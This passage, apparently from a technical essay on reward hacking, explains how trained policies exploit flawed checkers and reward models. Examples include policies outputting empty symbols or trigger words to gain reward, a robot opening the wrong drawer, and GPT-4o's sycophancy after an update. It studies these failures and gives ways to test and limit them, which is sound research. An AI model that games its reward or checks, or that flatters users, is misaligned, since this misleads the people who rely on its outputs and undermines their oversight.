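The difference is much larger when the policy can cause the false acceptance. In an experiment on arithmetic problems, researchers altered a rule-based checker so that it accepted any answer containing a certain word. When the word was "python", the share of problems solved dropped to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% for the unaltered checker. When the word was "Certainly", accuracy levelled off at 64.3%. A trigger that worked only half the time did no such damage. The checker was a written rule in every case, so writing an objective down does not protect it once it contains an error that the policy can exploit. Rules for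 checking answers have mostly been safer because they usually err by rejecting correct answers.

### How often rules reject correct answers

Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, tested three widely used rule-based checkers on answers to problems from four mathematics datasets. More than 99% of the answers the checkers accepted were correct. But they accepted only 86% of correct answers on average, and 78% on the hardest dataset. A rule may fail to match 3 hours with 180 minutes, for example. According to *TinyV* (2025), the main cause of false rejections is ordinary language in the answer or in the answer key.

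The rate also depends on details that nobody would call part of the objective. Gupta and Joshi describe an audit that ran four configurations of common checkers on the same mathematically equivalent ways of writing an answer. One accepted 95.2% of them and another only 53.8%. The audit also found that one checker wrongly accepted answers that were off by one whenever the correct answer was 10,000 or more.

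Huang and colleagues found that rules missed more correct answers as models became stronger, because stronger models solve problems with more complicated answers. An unchanged rule can therefore become a worse objective as the policy improves, just as a reward model can. Policies also adapt to false rejections. Gupta and Joshi mention one that started answering in Chinese because its checker rejected English answers.

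A learned checker can recover some of the lost answers. Huang and colleagues built a hybrid that applies the rules first, then uses a language model to check only the answers they reject. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model with three versions and averaged its best results on six mathematics benchmarks.

| Checker during training | Average score | Did the policy game it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
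| Rules only | 55.0 | No |
| Rules, then a general language model | 57.3 | No |
| Rules, then the same language model fine-tuned for checking | 55.6 | Yes, after about 450 iterations |

Fine-tuning had made the language model a better checker on ordinary answers. It recognised 62% of the correct answers that the rules had missed, up from 49%. But it also accepted meaningless text and single symbols such as an opening brace, and the policy learned to produce them. The opening brace also fooled a fine-tuned judge in Lyu and colleagues' tests. The training reward rose sharply while the share of answers that were really correct fell steeply. Huang and colleagues measured that share with GPT-4o, which sometimes accepts empty answers too, so the true fall may have been larger.

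The general language model was vulnerable too, accepting 23.6% of empty symbols when Huang and colleagues tested it directly. They suspect that their policy was too weak to discover this. xVerify, a different kind of learned checker, held up better. It gives its verdict immediately, without writing out reasoning that a strange answer could derail. In a full training run with its 3-billion-parameter version, the reward stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's verdicts.

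A learned checker helps more when answers are hard to check with rules. The hybrid's advantage over rules was 2.3 points on the mathematics data but 3.6 points on general science questions, where the rules recognised only 47% of correct answers. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* similarly found that a strong language-model checker was highly important when answers were harder to verify, and apparently less important for competition problems with numerical answers.

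### Why almost any proxy can be gamed

Skalse and colleagues asked whether an imperfect proxy could ever be completely safe to optimise. They call a proxy hackable if it ranks some pair of policies in the opposite order from the true reward. If no such pair exists, raising the proxy can never lower the true reward.

In their example, a robot cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and each clean room is worth 1 point to the owner. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable because it gives the robot a higher score for cleaning the attic alone than for cleaning the other two rooms, although the owner would prefer two clean rooms to one.

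A proxy that counts the attic and the bedroom but ignores the kitchen is safe, as long as the robot follows a fixed list of rooms. No list scores higher than another on the proxy while being worth less to the owner. But the guarantee disappears once the robot can act at random:

| Policy | Proxy score | Value to the owner |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Always clean the attic and kitchen | 1 | 2 |
| Clean the attic and bedroom on 60% of days, otherwise nothing | 1.2 | 1.2 |

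The worse policy now scores higher on the proxy. Skalse and colleagues prove that if every random policy is allowed, any proxy can be hacked in this way unless it gives all policies the same score, which leaves nothing to optimise, or ranks them exactly as the true reward does.

The proof is short for policies that can choose at random between two complete plans. If the proxy and the true reward never rank two policies in opposite orders, they must share a best policy and a worst one. We can rescale both so that the best policy gets 1 and the worst gets 0. Suppose some other policy then has a true value of 0.5 but a proxy score of 0.7. A policy that follows the best plan 60% of the time and the worst plan 40% of the time gets 0.6 on both measures. The proxy ranks this mixture below the other policy, but the true reward ranks it above. The same construction works for any difference between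 the two values, so an unhackable proxy must match the true reward on every policy after rescaling.

Skalse and colleagues use a longer argument for policies that choose each action separately with fixed probabilities. They also show that it doesn't help to consider only policies that score close to the maximum on the proxy, or only those that nearly always take the same action in the same situation. But for a finite list of policies, there is always some unhackable proxy that differs from the true reward, as with the robot that has a fixed list of rooms.

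The proof by Skalse and colleagues applies to a proxy reward wherever it came from, so a test suite that misses one bug is hackable in the same sense as a reward model. They conclude that learned rewards are "almost certainly hackable" and so cannot be safely optimised, but their theorem gives no reason to trust a written reward more, unless it is exactly what people want. They also point out that a reward for a narrow task, such as cleaning, is hackable because it is a proxy for everything the owner cares about.

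The result is also less alarming than it sounds, because the definition is so strict. It counts any reversal, however small, even if training would never produce the two policies. It even counts good behaviour that the proxy fails to reward. Skalse and colleagues remark that a robot learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to solve climate change on the way, so it hardly matters if the proxy would undervalue that. They stress that a hackable proxy is far from certain to be hacked, and that engineers have usually avoided the problem in practice.

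*Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines reward hacking in a way that is closer to what engineers worry about and covers both learned and written proxies. The proxy must correlate with the true reward on the behaviour of a starting policy, and reward hacking occurs if the optimised policy has a lower true reward than the starting one. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes this definition as less strict than the one from Skalse and colleagues.

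A proxy can be hackable under one definition but not the other. Suppose the robot starts by cleaning each room with a probability of one half, which is worth 1.5 points on average. Under this policy, the proxy that ignores the kitchen has a correlation of 0.82 with the true reward. Any policy that maximises the proxy cleans at least the attic and bedroom, which is worth 2 points or more. The proxy is hackable under the strict definition but not under the later one, because fully optimising it still leaves the owner better off. Gans's reward model, which had a correlation of 0.88, is hackable under both definitions, since full optimisation leads to the worst answer.

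### Which objective has the smaller error

A learned metric is the better choice when it reduces specification error by more than the learning error it adds. No study has measured both errors across a range of tasks, so the next table is a judgement based on the evidence for each task. It assumes moderate optimisation. More optimisation usually makes a learned metric a worse choice relative to a written objective.

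| Task | Objective with the smaller total error | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Winning at Go | Written: the result of the game | The rule is exactly what the player wants. |
| Mathematics with short numerical answers | Written: comparison with an answer key | Rules almost never accept a wrong answer and recognise most correct ones. |
| Mathematics and science with answers in many forms | Rules first, then a learned checker | Rules alone can miss half of the correct answers, but a learned checker needs testing against empty and meaningless ones. |
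| Repairing software | Written: tests that people have reviewed and the policy cannot alter | Running the code gives direct evidence, though tests can reject good repairs and accept bad ones. |
| Keeping reasoning in one language | Written: share of words in that language | Counting words measures this well, at a small cost in performance on other tasks. |
| Summarising a post or article | Learned: reward model | ROUGE agrees with people no better than chance on good summaries. |
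| Choosing among ordinary translations | Learned: metric trained on human ratings | Word overlap penalises good paraphrases, though learned metrics can miss wrong numbers. |
| Writing a poem or answering an open request | Learned: reward model | Nobody has a rule that comes close to what people want. |

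## How to check a learned metric before optimising against it

Engineers usually test a learned metric on outputs like the ones it was trained on, but the optimiser will soon produce different ones. A useful check therefore has to test whether the metric correctly ranks the outputs that optimisation will produce. Those outputs are not available before optimisation starts, so every check uses some substitute for them.

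### Held-out accuracy

The usual way to check a learned metric is to test it on pairs of outputs that people have compared and that were kept out of training. Held-out accuracy is the share of these pairs in which the metric gives the higher score to the output that people preferred.

In one case, accuracy would tell engineers everything they need. Suppose each score is true quality plus an independent normal error, as in the example of the 100 answers. Accuracy on random pairs then depends only on the shrinkage factor b, the share of a high score that reflects true quality:

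accuracy = 1/2 + arcsin(√b)/π.

If the errors vary as much as true quality does, b is 0.5 and the metric ranks 75% of pairs correctly. If it ranks 90% correctly, b is 0.90. Under these assumptions, optimising harder would never reduce quality, and a more accurate metric would always be a better objective.

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, tested how well accuracy predicts the result of optimisation. They trained ten reward models from the same 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, each on data with a different share of the labels reversed. Each reward model served in turn as the gold model, with the other nine as proxies, which gave 90 pairs. They then optimised a policy against each reward model, using best-of-n or PPO without a KL penalty, and calculated how much of the possible gain each proxy had delivered:

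share of gain = (gold score after optimising the proxy − starting gold score) / (gold score after optimising the gold model − starting gold score).

Wen and colleagues measured accuracy on RewardBench, a widely used set of test comparisons. Its rank correlation with the share of gain was 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.61 for PPO. They call the relationship weak, which seems too harsh for best-of-n. But proxies with similar accuracy often led to quite different gains, so accuracy was a poor guide to choosing between them. In some pairs with similar accuracy, the gold score eventually fell for one proxy but not the other, which could not happen if all the errors were independent and normal.

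These reward models differed only in how many of their labels were wrong. Reward models from different developers also differ in their data and in the language models they start from, so accuracy may predict even less about them.

The choice of test pairs also matters. Accuracy was most informative for PPO on pairs of one top answer and one middling answer, while pairs of a middling and a poor answer worked better for best-of-n. Wen and colleagues suggest this is because PPO moves the policy further, so the reward model has to judge better answers correctly. This fits Bai and colleagues' finding that reward models are less accurate on answers from policies trained by reinforcement learning.

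Testing on the starting policy's own answers did not reliably help. Compared with using the original RewardBench answers, it lowered the correlation for best-of-n from 0.75 to 0.64 and raised it for PPO from 0.61 to 0.65. The starting policy's answers come from the model that will be optimised, but before optimisation has changed it.

### What reward-model benchmarks predict

Newer benchmarks use harder comparisons. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,865 requests, most of them unpublished questions from real users. For most requests, the reward model must give its highest score to the one good answer out of four, so guessing would earn 25%. The benchmark covers factual accuracy, precise instructions, mathematics, safety, staying on topic and questions with several equally good answers. Leading reward models scored about 20 points lower on it than on the original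 RewardBench.

Malik and colleagues used 113 reward models to choose among 16 answers to each question from seven other tests. The correlation between a reward model's benchmark score and the quality of its choices was 0.87. The models ranged from very poor to very good, which makes a high correlation easier to achieve, but the result is still strong evidence that the benchmark is useful for best-of-n.

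The benchmark was much less useful for reinforcement learning. The researchers used PPO to train Tulu 3 8B SFT, an open language model, against 17 of the reward models. Before this training, the language model averaged 54.1 on nine tests.

| Reward models | Benchmark score | Best-of-16 result | Policy's score after PPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nine built on Tulu models, with data matching the PPO requests | 49.8–68.7 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
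| Two built on Tulu, with other data | 65.6–66.7 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Three built on Llama 3.1 Instruct | 69.4–72.9 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |
| Three trained to be poor, on reversed preferences | 6.1–42.0 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |

The reward models built on Llama had the best benchmark scores and made the best choices among 16 answers, but they barely improved the policy. Without the three deliberately poor reward models, the rank correlation between benchmark score and PPO result is about −0.7. Among the nine in the first row, a 19-point gap in benchmark score made almost no difference to the policy. Malik and colleagues therefore advise engineers to apply a high-scoring reward model's training recipe to a model related to their own policy, instead of using the high-scoring model itself.

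Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, used human votes to test nine popular reward models. They had each reward model choose good and bad answers written by Llama 3.1 8B, and trained a copy of Llama on each set of choices. Users of Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two anonymous chatbots, then cast 12,190 votes. The best copy rated 38 points above the original Llama, which means people would prefer it about 55% of the time. Four of the nine copies rated slightly below the original, although the differences were within the margin of error.

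Scores on the original RewardBench were negatively correlated with these ratings. Accuracy on a large set of votes from Chatbot Arena was a better predictor, with a correlation of 0.77, but with nine reward models the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.2 to 0.95. Frick and colleagues also compared many possible predictors, so the best one probably did well partly by chance. Reward models' lowest category scores predicted the ratings better than their averages did, which suggests checking a model's worst category as well as its average. A policy can exploit a reward model's weakness on one kind of request even if the model is accurate on the rest.

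*R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) later compared Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, two judges that explain their decisions before choosing an answer. Their scores differed by less than one percentage point on each of three benchmarks. The paper then used each judge to train the same 8-billion-parameter policy. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but the policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving on other tests, while the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed.

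Lai and colleagues looked for the difference in the judges' explanations. On RewardBench 2, 37% of RRM-32B's correct choices came with a bad reason, such as praising bullet points in a reply whose real merit was sympathy. For Qwen3-14B, the figure was 20%. Reading a sample of explanations is an easy extra check, but a comparison of two judges isn't enough to establish that bad reasons caused the collapse. Another language model, Gemini 3 Pro, wrote the reference explanations and assessed whether the judges' explanations matched them, so its errors may have affected the figures.

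An accurate metric can also score answers too similarly to be useful for training. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an 8-billion-parameter judge that was accurate on a fixed test set but gave nearly the same high reward to every answer in a group, so the policy had almost nothing to learn from. A 1.7-billion-parameter judge gave more varied rewards and produced a better policy.

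Benchmarks haven't clearly become better at predicting results. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests reward models on individual users' preferences, reports rank correlations of 0.26 with best-of-n results and 0.37 with PPO results. Two older datasets adapted for the same purpose had lower correlations, from 0.03 to 0.14. Engineers can use a benchmark to reject poor reward models, but it is a weak basis for choosing among good ones.

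### Errors hidden by a good average

Even if a policy improves, the metric used to train it may not be sound. *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (2026), a survey of metrics that estimate how much of a task a robot has completed, points out that a policy's performance also depends on how the robot explores and how the experiment is set up.

In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) describe a case where both the metric and the policy looked good. They trained a simulated robot arm to open the middle drawer of a cabinet. The reward came from Robometer, a learned metric that uses eight images of an attempt to estimate the probability that it succeeded. Before this training, the robot succeeded in 17.2% of attempts, opened the wrong drawer in 14.1%, and failed in some other way in 68.7%.

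Robometer separated successes from failures well. A random success scored higher than a random failure 85% of the time. But this average combined two very different results:

0.85 = 0.17 × 0.54 + 0.83 × 0.91.

Wrong-drawer attempts made up 17% of the failures, and Robometer scored a success above one of them only 54% of the time, hardly better than chance. The other 83% of failures were mostly attempts that achieved little, and Robometer scored a success above one of those 91% of the time, so its average over all failures hid how poorly it did on wrong-drawer attempts.

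Training against Robometer raised the success rate by 10.2 percentage points and the wrong-drawer rate by 10.9. Training with the simulator's exact record of whether the task was complete raised the success rate by 13.9 points and the wrong-drawer rate by only 1.6, which is within the margin of error. The problem carried over to a real robot, which opened the wrong drawer in 8.3% of trials before training, 24.2% after training against Robometer, and 10.0% after training on the exact record.

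The formula from Gans's example, in which a KL penalty of weight β makes new probabilities proportional to old ones times e^(r/β), explains why both rates rose. When β is large, e^(r/β) is close to 1 + r/β, so the share p of any kind of outcome becomes approximately

p × (1 + (average score of that outcome − average score of all outcomes)/β).

An outcome becomes more common if its average score is above the overall average, even if successes score higher. Successes averaged 0.64, wrong-drawer attempts 0.61 and all attempts 0.32, so the other failures must have averaged about 0.18. If every attempt had its group's average score and β were 0.5, successes would rise from 17% to 30% under the exact formula, and wrong-drawer attempts from 14% to 23%. The actual rates after training were 27% and 25%.

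Luo and colleagues turned this rule into a check that engineers can run before training. The engineers run the starting policy on the task, label each attempt as a success, a wrong-object failure or another failure, and score all the attempts with the metric. If wrong-object attempts score higher on average than the attempts they could replace, the check predicts that training will make them more common.

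In the drawer task, an attempt at the wrong drawer could replace any other attempt. In a second task, the robot had to stack a red cube and ignore a decoy. The starting policy chose a cube by its position, so stacking the decoy mainly replaced stacking the red cube. The check therefore compared those two outcomes.

| Task and metric | Wrong-object attempts' average score | Average score of attempts they could replace | Predicted rise? | Wrong-object rate before and after training |
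| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Drawer, Robometer | 0.61 | 0.32 | Yes | 14% → 25% |
| Drawer, RoboReward-8B | 0.95 | 0.79 | Yes | 14% → 26% |
| Drawer, corrected Robometer | 0.19 | 0.27 | No | 14% → 16% |
| Stacking, Robometer | 0.67 | 0.55 | Yes | 20% → 69% |
| Stacking, corrected Robometer | 0.01 | 0.55 | No | 20% → 0% |

The corrected version of Robometer scored each attempt after the simulator had reset every object the instruction didn't name to its starting position, so a robot got no credit for opening the wrong drawer.

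The check's predictions were correct in all nine studies, and Luo and colleagues made seven of the predictions before training. The check needed between 120 and 512 attempts, compared with 5,040 for a single training run. However, the evidence covers only two tasks, and the check works only for a kind of mistake that someone has thought to label and that the starting policy makes often enough to measure.

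### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI had no such label for flattery when it updated GPT-4o in April 2025. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the update got through the company's checks. Sycophancy here means trying to please users, including by flattering them and by encouraging their doubts, anger and impulsive plans.

The update combined a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings with fresher data and better use of the chatbot's memory of past conversations. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Users' ratings probably added to the problem because they sometimes favour agreeable answers. Lambert suspects that reinforcement learning always improves whichever objective is easiest to move.

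The tests on fixed questions and the trial with a small group of users had looked good. Some expert testers had sensed a problem but had not identified it as sycophancy, and some were more concerned about the chatbot's tone and style.

None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy, although OpenAI had discussed the risk for some time. The safety tests that could block a release mostly covered harm by malicious users. OpenAI had to choose between the good test results and the experts' impressions, and released the update because the users who tried it had responded well.

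The user trial was a weak check because it relied partly on the same kind of evidence as the new reward. OpenAI judges such trials by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, choices between two answers, and how much people use the chatbot. If users give flattering answers a thumbs-up, a more flattering chatbot will do better in both training and the trial. Similarly, optimising one translation metric inflates scores on related metrics.

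*Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a post on OpenAI's community forum, quotes the company's first explanation, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". A brief trial can't show whether people will still value an answer after acting on it. OpenAI has since said it will add tests for sycophancy and block a release over behaviour problems even when user trials look good.

### A stress test with best-of-n

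Engineers can get closer to the outputs of optimisation by optimising a little and having people judge the result. Best-of-n is convenient for this because it needs no training and lets them increase the pressure in steps. A test might work as follows:

1. Collect 800 requests of the kind the policy will receive.
2. Draw 256 answers to each from the starting policy and score them with the metric.
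3. For each request, keep the highest-scoring of the first 1, 4, 16, 64 and 256 answers.
4. Draw one more answer to each request at random. Ask trusted judges whether they prefer it or the selected answer, without telling them which is which.
5. Plot the share of selected answers that judges prefer against the average metric score.

The judges should have more knowledge or more time than the people who labelled the training data. Otherwise they may repeat the labellers' mistakes. Another learned metric is a poor replacement for the judges if it resembles the one under test.

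The next table gives invented results for one reward model. The average score is in standard deviations above the starting policy's average, assuming the scores are normally distributed. At n = 1, both answers are random draws, so the preference rate is 50% by definition.

| n | KL from the starting policy (nats) | Average score | Win rate on the metric | Judges prefer the selected answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
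| 1 | 0 | 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 4 | 0.64 | 1.0 | 80% | 60% |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.8 | 94.1% | 65% |
| 64 | 3.17 | 2.3 | 98.5% | 61% |
| 256 | 4.55 | 2.8 | 99.6% | 48% |

On the plot, the preference rate rises from 50% at a score of 0 to 65% at a score of 1.8, then falls to 48% at 2.8. The gains stop at about n = 16, so the metric is useful for choosing among 16 answers, but choosing among 256 would lose all of the benefit.

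Part of the gap between the last two columns comes from judges disagreeing when answers are similar, rather than from the metric's errors. The fall after n = 16 is stronger evidence of those errors, because disagreement alone would flatten the curve but not make it fall.

### How many judgements the test needs

A preference rate based on 800 judgements has a margin of error of about 3.5 percentage points, so 65% is clearly different from 48% but could differ from 61% by chance.

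To detect a change from 50% to 55%, the number of judgements required is

(1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.84 × √(0.55 × 0.45))² / 0.05² ≈ 780.

The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real change. A change of 5 points is about what the best of the nine reward models achieved in Frick and colleagues' experiment. Detecting a change half as large takes four times as many judgements.

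Comparing two values of n takes more judgements because both preference rates are uncertain. To tell 60% from 65%, engineers need about 1,470 judgements at each n, or 2,940 in total. Asking judges to compare the two selected answers directly needs fewer. Under the Bradley–Terry model, answers that beat a random draw 65% of the time should beat answers that do so 60% of the time in about 55% of comparisons. Telling 55% from an even split takes roughly 700 to 800 judgements, around a quarter as many.

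The test needs more judgements when judges are unreliable. If they choose the worse answer at random a quarter of the time, a true difference of 5 points shrinks to 2.5, and the number of judgements needed rises from 780 to about 3,100. Engineers should also measure the best n again on new requests before quoting its preference rate, because the optimiser's curse applies to this choice too.

A learned metric can be tested without human judges on tasks whose answers a program can check. Frick and colleagues had reward models choose among up to 32 answers per question, on general knowledge, science, mathematics, programming and following instructions. On the programming questions, many of the reward models chose worse answers as the number of candidates grew, which a single accuracy figure would not have shown.

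### Outputs that sampling never draws

A metric that passes the stress test at n = 256 may still fail under reinforcement learning. Lambert notes that reinforcement learning used about ten times as much KL divergence as best-of-n in Gao and colleagues' experiments. Frick and colleagues write that choosing among 32 answers moves a policy about as far as PPO does, which can be true of a short or tightly restricted run.

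The test can hardly detect rare outputs. Suppose the starting policy gives a certain bad answer once in a million draws, and the metric scores it above everything else. The 204,800 answers in the test have only an 18% chance of including it. Even if it appears once, it changes the result for one request in 800, which is too little to notice.

Reinforcement learning can also build up, in stages, an output that the starting policy would almost never produce. Suppose the metric gives a small bonus for each of ten stock phrases, and the starting policy uses each one independently in 5% of its answers. All ten would appear together in about one answer in 10 trillion. In a test that samples 256 answers, the one with the most stock phrases will usually have three, which may do little harm. But reinforcement learning can make each phrase more common separately, because each added phrase raises the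 score slightly. After enough training, the policy may use all ten in every answer, even though none of the answers in the test did.

This gap between the two methods matters in practice. Of the reward models that Malik and colleagues trained policies against, the ones built on Llama were best at choosing among 16 answers but gave some of the worst results with PPO.

Engineers can catch some of the errors that sampling would miss by testing the metric on empty answers, repeated requests, very long texts and strings found by an automatic search. They can also run reinforcement learning briefly on a small policy and have judges compare its answers with those of the starting policy. This takes more compute than best-of-n, and a larger policy or a longer run may still expose different errors, so engineers need to keep checking once full training begins.

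## How to limit the damage during optimisation

A learned metric can pass every test and still have errors that will show up in full training. Engineers can reduce the harm by keeping the policy close to its starting point, scoring its outputs pessimistically, collecting new labels as the policy changes, and using exact rules wherever they apply. These measures weaken different premises of the argument against optimising hard on a learned metric, so they can work together.

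### KL penalties and early stopping

Early stopping and KL penalties both limit how far the optimiser moves towards outputs unlike those in the reward model's training data. With early stopping, engineers save copies of the policy during training and keep the last one that trusted judges preferred to earlier copies. A KL penalty grows as the policy diverges from a reference policy, usually the one it started from, so training settles where further change would increase the penalty more than the reward model's score.

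Gao and colleagues tested whether a KL penalty does anything that early stopping does not. They trained a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against a reward model of the same size, using several penalty weights, and compared the gold scores at each KL divergence. All the runs followed the same curve. A heavier penalty made the gold score level off sooner but did not raise it at any given divergence.

The penalty raised the proxy score at a given divergence, presumably because it discouraged changes that earned no reward. Since the gold score stayed the same, all of the extra proxy score was overestimation. Gao and colleagues therefore left the penalty out of their other experiments, though they warn that the result may depend heavily on the training settings.

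PPO itself also limits how far each update can move the policy from a recent version of itself. This slows the drift from the starting policy too, and it seemed to lead to less overoptimisation than the explicit penalty, though Gao and colleagues do not know why.

If a penalty only imitates early stopping, its main advantage is that engineers don't have to catch the right moment to stop. But they still have to choose the penalty's weight, and if it is too low, the policy will settle beyond the point where quality peaks.

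KL divergence is also a poor measure of some dangerous changes. Because it depends on the logarithm of the change in probability, a policy can make a rare output vastly more common while increasing the divergence only modestly. This is also why the penalty can fail when errors are heavy-tailed. In the earlier example, raising one bad answer from a billionth of the policy's output to half of it produced a divergence of only 9.7 nats. Choosing the best of 43,000 answers produces the same divergence, although it makes no answer more than 43,000 times as likely.

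*Correlated Proxies* recommends a penalty based on the chi-squared divergence instead:

χ²(q ‖ p) = the average, over outputs y drawn from q, of q(y) / p(y), minus 1.

Chi-squared divergence, which drops the logarithm from KL, is about 22,000 for best-of-43,000 and 250 million for the policy that gives the bad answer half the time. *Correlated Proxies* reports that a chi-squared penalty prevented reward hacking better than KL in several settings, including RLHF.

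The chi-squared divergence also limits how much the metric's average overestimate can grow. By a standard result, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

increase in average overestimate ≤ √χ² × standard deviation of the metric's errors on the starting policy's outputs.

If the errors have a standard deviation of 0.1 and the divergence is 4, the average overestimate can rise by at most 0.2.

Engineers can't measure that standard deviation reliably, because it includes errors on outputs they haven't tested. Suppose the metric is exact except that it overrates the one-in-a-billion answer by 1 point. The standard deviation of its errors is then about 0.00003. Multiplying this by the square root of 250 million gives a limit of 0.5 points, which matches the actual increase when the policy gives that answer half the time. But engineers who tested a few thousand answers would almost certainly find no errors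 and calculate a limit of zero.

*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* penalises steep gradients during training instead of measuring distance from the starting policy. This favours policies whose reward changes little when their weights change slightly.

### How much divergence the data can support

Engineers who limit KL divergence must still choose the limit. Aouad and colleagues propose increasing it in proportion to the logarithm of the number of comparisons used to train the reward model.

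The recommendation follows from the paper's upper bound on the possible gain, which stops rising once the budget exceeds log(1 + 2pM), where M is the number of comparisons and p is the share of responses that suit any given prompt. Going over that budget adds risk with no possible benefit, while staying under it leaves some of the information in the labels unused.

| Comparisons | Largest useful budget if every response suits every prompt (nats) | If one response in a thousand does (nats) |
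| --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 7.6 | 1.1 |
| 10,000 | 9.9 | 3.0 |
| 100,000 | 12.2 | 5.3 |
| 1,000,000 | 14.5 | 7.6 |

Nobody knows p for a real set of prompts, and the two columns differ by up to 7 nats, so the formula cannot set a budget by itself, but it is more useful for adjusting one. Once pM is large, collecting ten times as many comparisons justifies raising the budget by about 2.3 nats. A team whose tests showed quality peaking at 6 nats with 20,000 comparisons might therefore try about 8 nats with 200,000, and then test again.

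The evidence for this rule is indirect. Aouad and colleagues fitted their formula to the height of the quality peak, not to the divergence at which it occurred. Their largest sample, 8,192 answers per prompt, corresponds to only 8 nats, less than several of the budgets in the table. They also did not train any policies, and a budget found with best-of-n will not carry over to reinforcement learning, which uses up divergence faster.

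### Ensembles and pessimistic scoring

An ensemble is a group of reward models that score the same output. It is meant to make overestimates harder for the optimiser to exploit. If the models make different mistakes, an output that one of them badly overrates will usually get an ordinary score from the others.

Engineers first put the models' scores on a common scale, since a reward model's raw score has no fixed zero. They can then average the scores, take the lowest, or use a lower bound such as the average minus one standard deviation. The next table gives invented scores for three answers.

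| Answer | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Average | Lowest | Average minus one standard deviation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Good | 2.0 | 1.8 | 2.1 | 1.97 | 1.8 | 1.84 |
| Bad, overrated by one model | 6.0 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 2.30 | 0.3 | −0.32 |
| Bad, overrated by all three | 3.0 | 3.2 | 2.9 | 3.03 | 2.9 | 2.91 |

Averaging the scores ranks both bad answers above the good one. Using the lowest score or the lower bound correctly rejects the answer that only one model overrates, but no way of combining the scores can reject the answer that all three overrate.

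Averaging several metrics helps less when they share errors. In the earlier example of choosing the best of 100 answers, averaging five metrics with independent errors raises the chosen answer's average quality from 1.77 to 2.29, not far below the 2.51 achieved with an exact metric. If half of each metric's error variance comes from a mistake they all share, averaging five metrics raises it only to 1.98, and adding more metrics can't raise it above 2.05.

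Two studies from 2023 tested this approach on language models. Coste, Anwar and colleagues found that it reduced overoptimisation (*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*). *Helping or Herding?*, by Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, found that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking", as policies could still exploit errors that all the reward models shared. This is a serious limitation because reward models trained on the same comparisons tend to learn the same biases.

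Pessimism can also help without an ensemble. Many reward functions may fit a set of comparisons almost equally well, and a pessimistic method scores a policy by the lowest value any of them assigns it. Aouad and colleagues cite a 2023 proof by Zhu, Jordan and Jiao for linear reward models. The proof shows that a policy trained on the best-fitting reward can fail, while one trained on the pessimistic version succeeds if the comparisons cover the relevant outputs well enough. Conservative objective models apply a similar idea to engineering designs.

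More recently, *PIRA* (Xue, 2025) tested a less compute-intensive substitute for an ensemble. Its reward model is trained to read an instruction to judge the answer, followed by the request and the answer. The final score is an average over six differently worded instructions and over 12 passes through the final layer, each with a different random part of that layer switched off.

Xue used PPO with a very small KL penalty to train a policy with 1.5 billion parameters, and scored it with a gold model of 7 billion parameters. When the policy was trained against an ordinary reward model, KL divergence rose sharply and the gold score rose and then fell. KL divergence stayed bounded and the gold score rose throughout training when the averaged reward model was used instead.

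This result is encouraging, but averaging may have contributed little to it. On six sets of human and AI preferences, a reward model built on Llama 3 8B had an average accuracy of 65.0%. Averaging over random passes raised it to only 65.1%, and averaging the weights of three saved copies of the model raised it to 65.5%. Adding the instruction to weight averaging raised it to 69.3%, close to the full method's 69.8%. Better accuracy may therefore have delayed the decline.

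All of Xue's scores also came from one network, so averaging could not remove an error in what that network had learned. The policy, reward model and gold model all belonged to the Qwen2.5 family, so the gold score would not have revealed any error they shared. The 12 passes through the final layer added about 7% to the scoring time, while scoring with six instructions took six times as much computation.

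Taking the lowest score from an ensemble of reward models can also penalise good answers, because the models may disagree about an answer that is unlike anything in their training data. The policy would then learn to avoid such answers. Engineers who use ensembles get the most from models that differ in their training data and starting networks, but they still need outside judges to detect errors that the models share.

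### Fresh labels

New human labels can correct the reward model during optimisation. At intervals, people compare answers from the current policy, and engineers retrain the reward model on the old and new comparisons before they continue training the policy. If the policy has learned to exploit an error in the reward model, many of the answers people compare will contain that error. Labelling these answers is much more likely to reveal it than labelling the starting policy's answers, which might contain it once in a million draws.

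Gao and colleagues' estimate of the benefit comes from applying their formula for reinforcement learning to each of k equal rounds. If the total distance is d, each round raises the gold score by

(d/k) × (α − β log(d/k)).

Adding up the k rounds gives

d × (α − β log d + β log k).

The gain from retraining is therefore β log k for each unit of distance. In the earlier example, where α was 0.5 and β was 0.2, the gold score peaked at 0.90 in a single round. Covering the same distance in two rounds would give 1.52, and in four rounds 2.14.

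The prediction soon becomes implausible as rounds are added. If every round continued to its own peak, ten rounds would bring ten times the gain of one, even though there is a limit to how much answers can improve. Retraining also leaves the α term unchanged, so under this formula it does not reduce the quality lost to ordinary noise in the scores.

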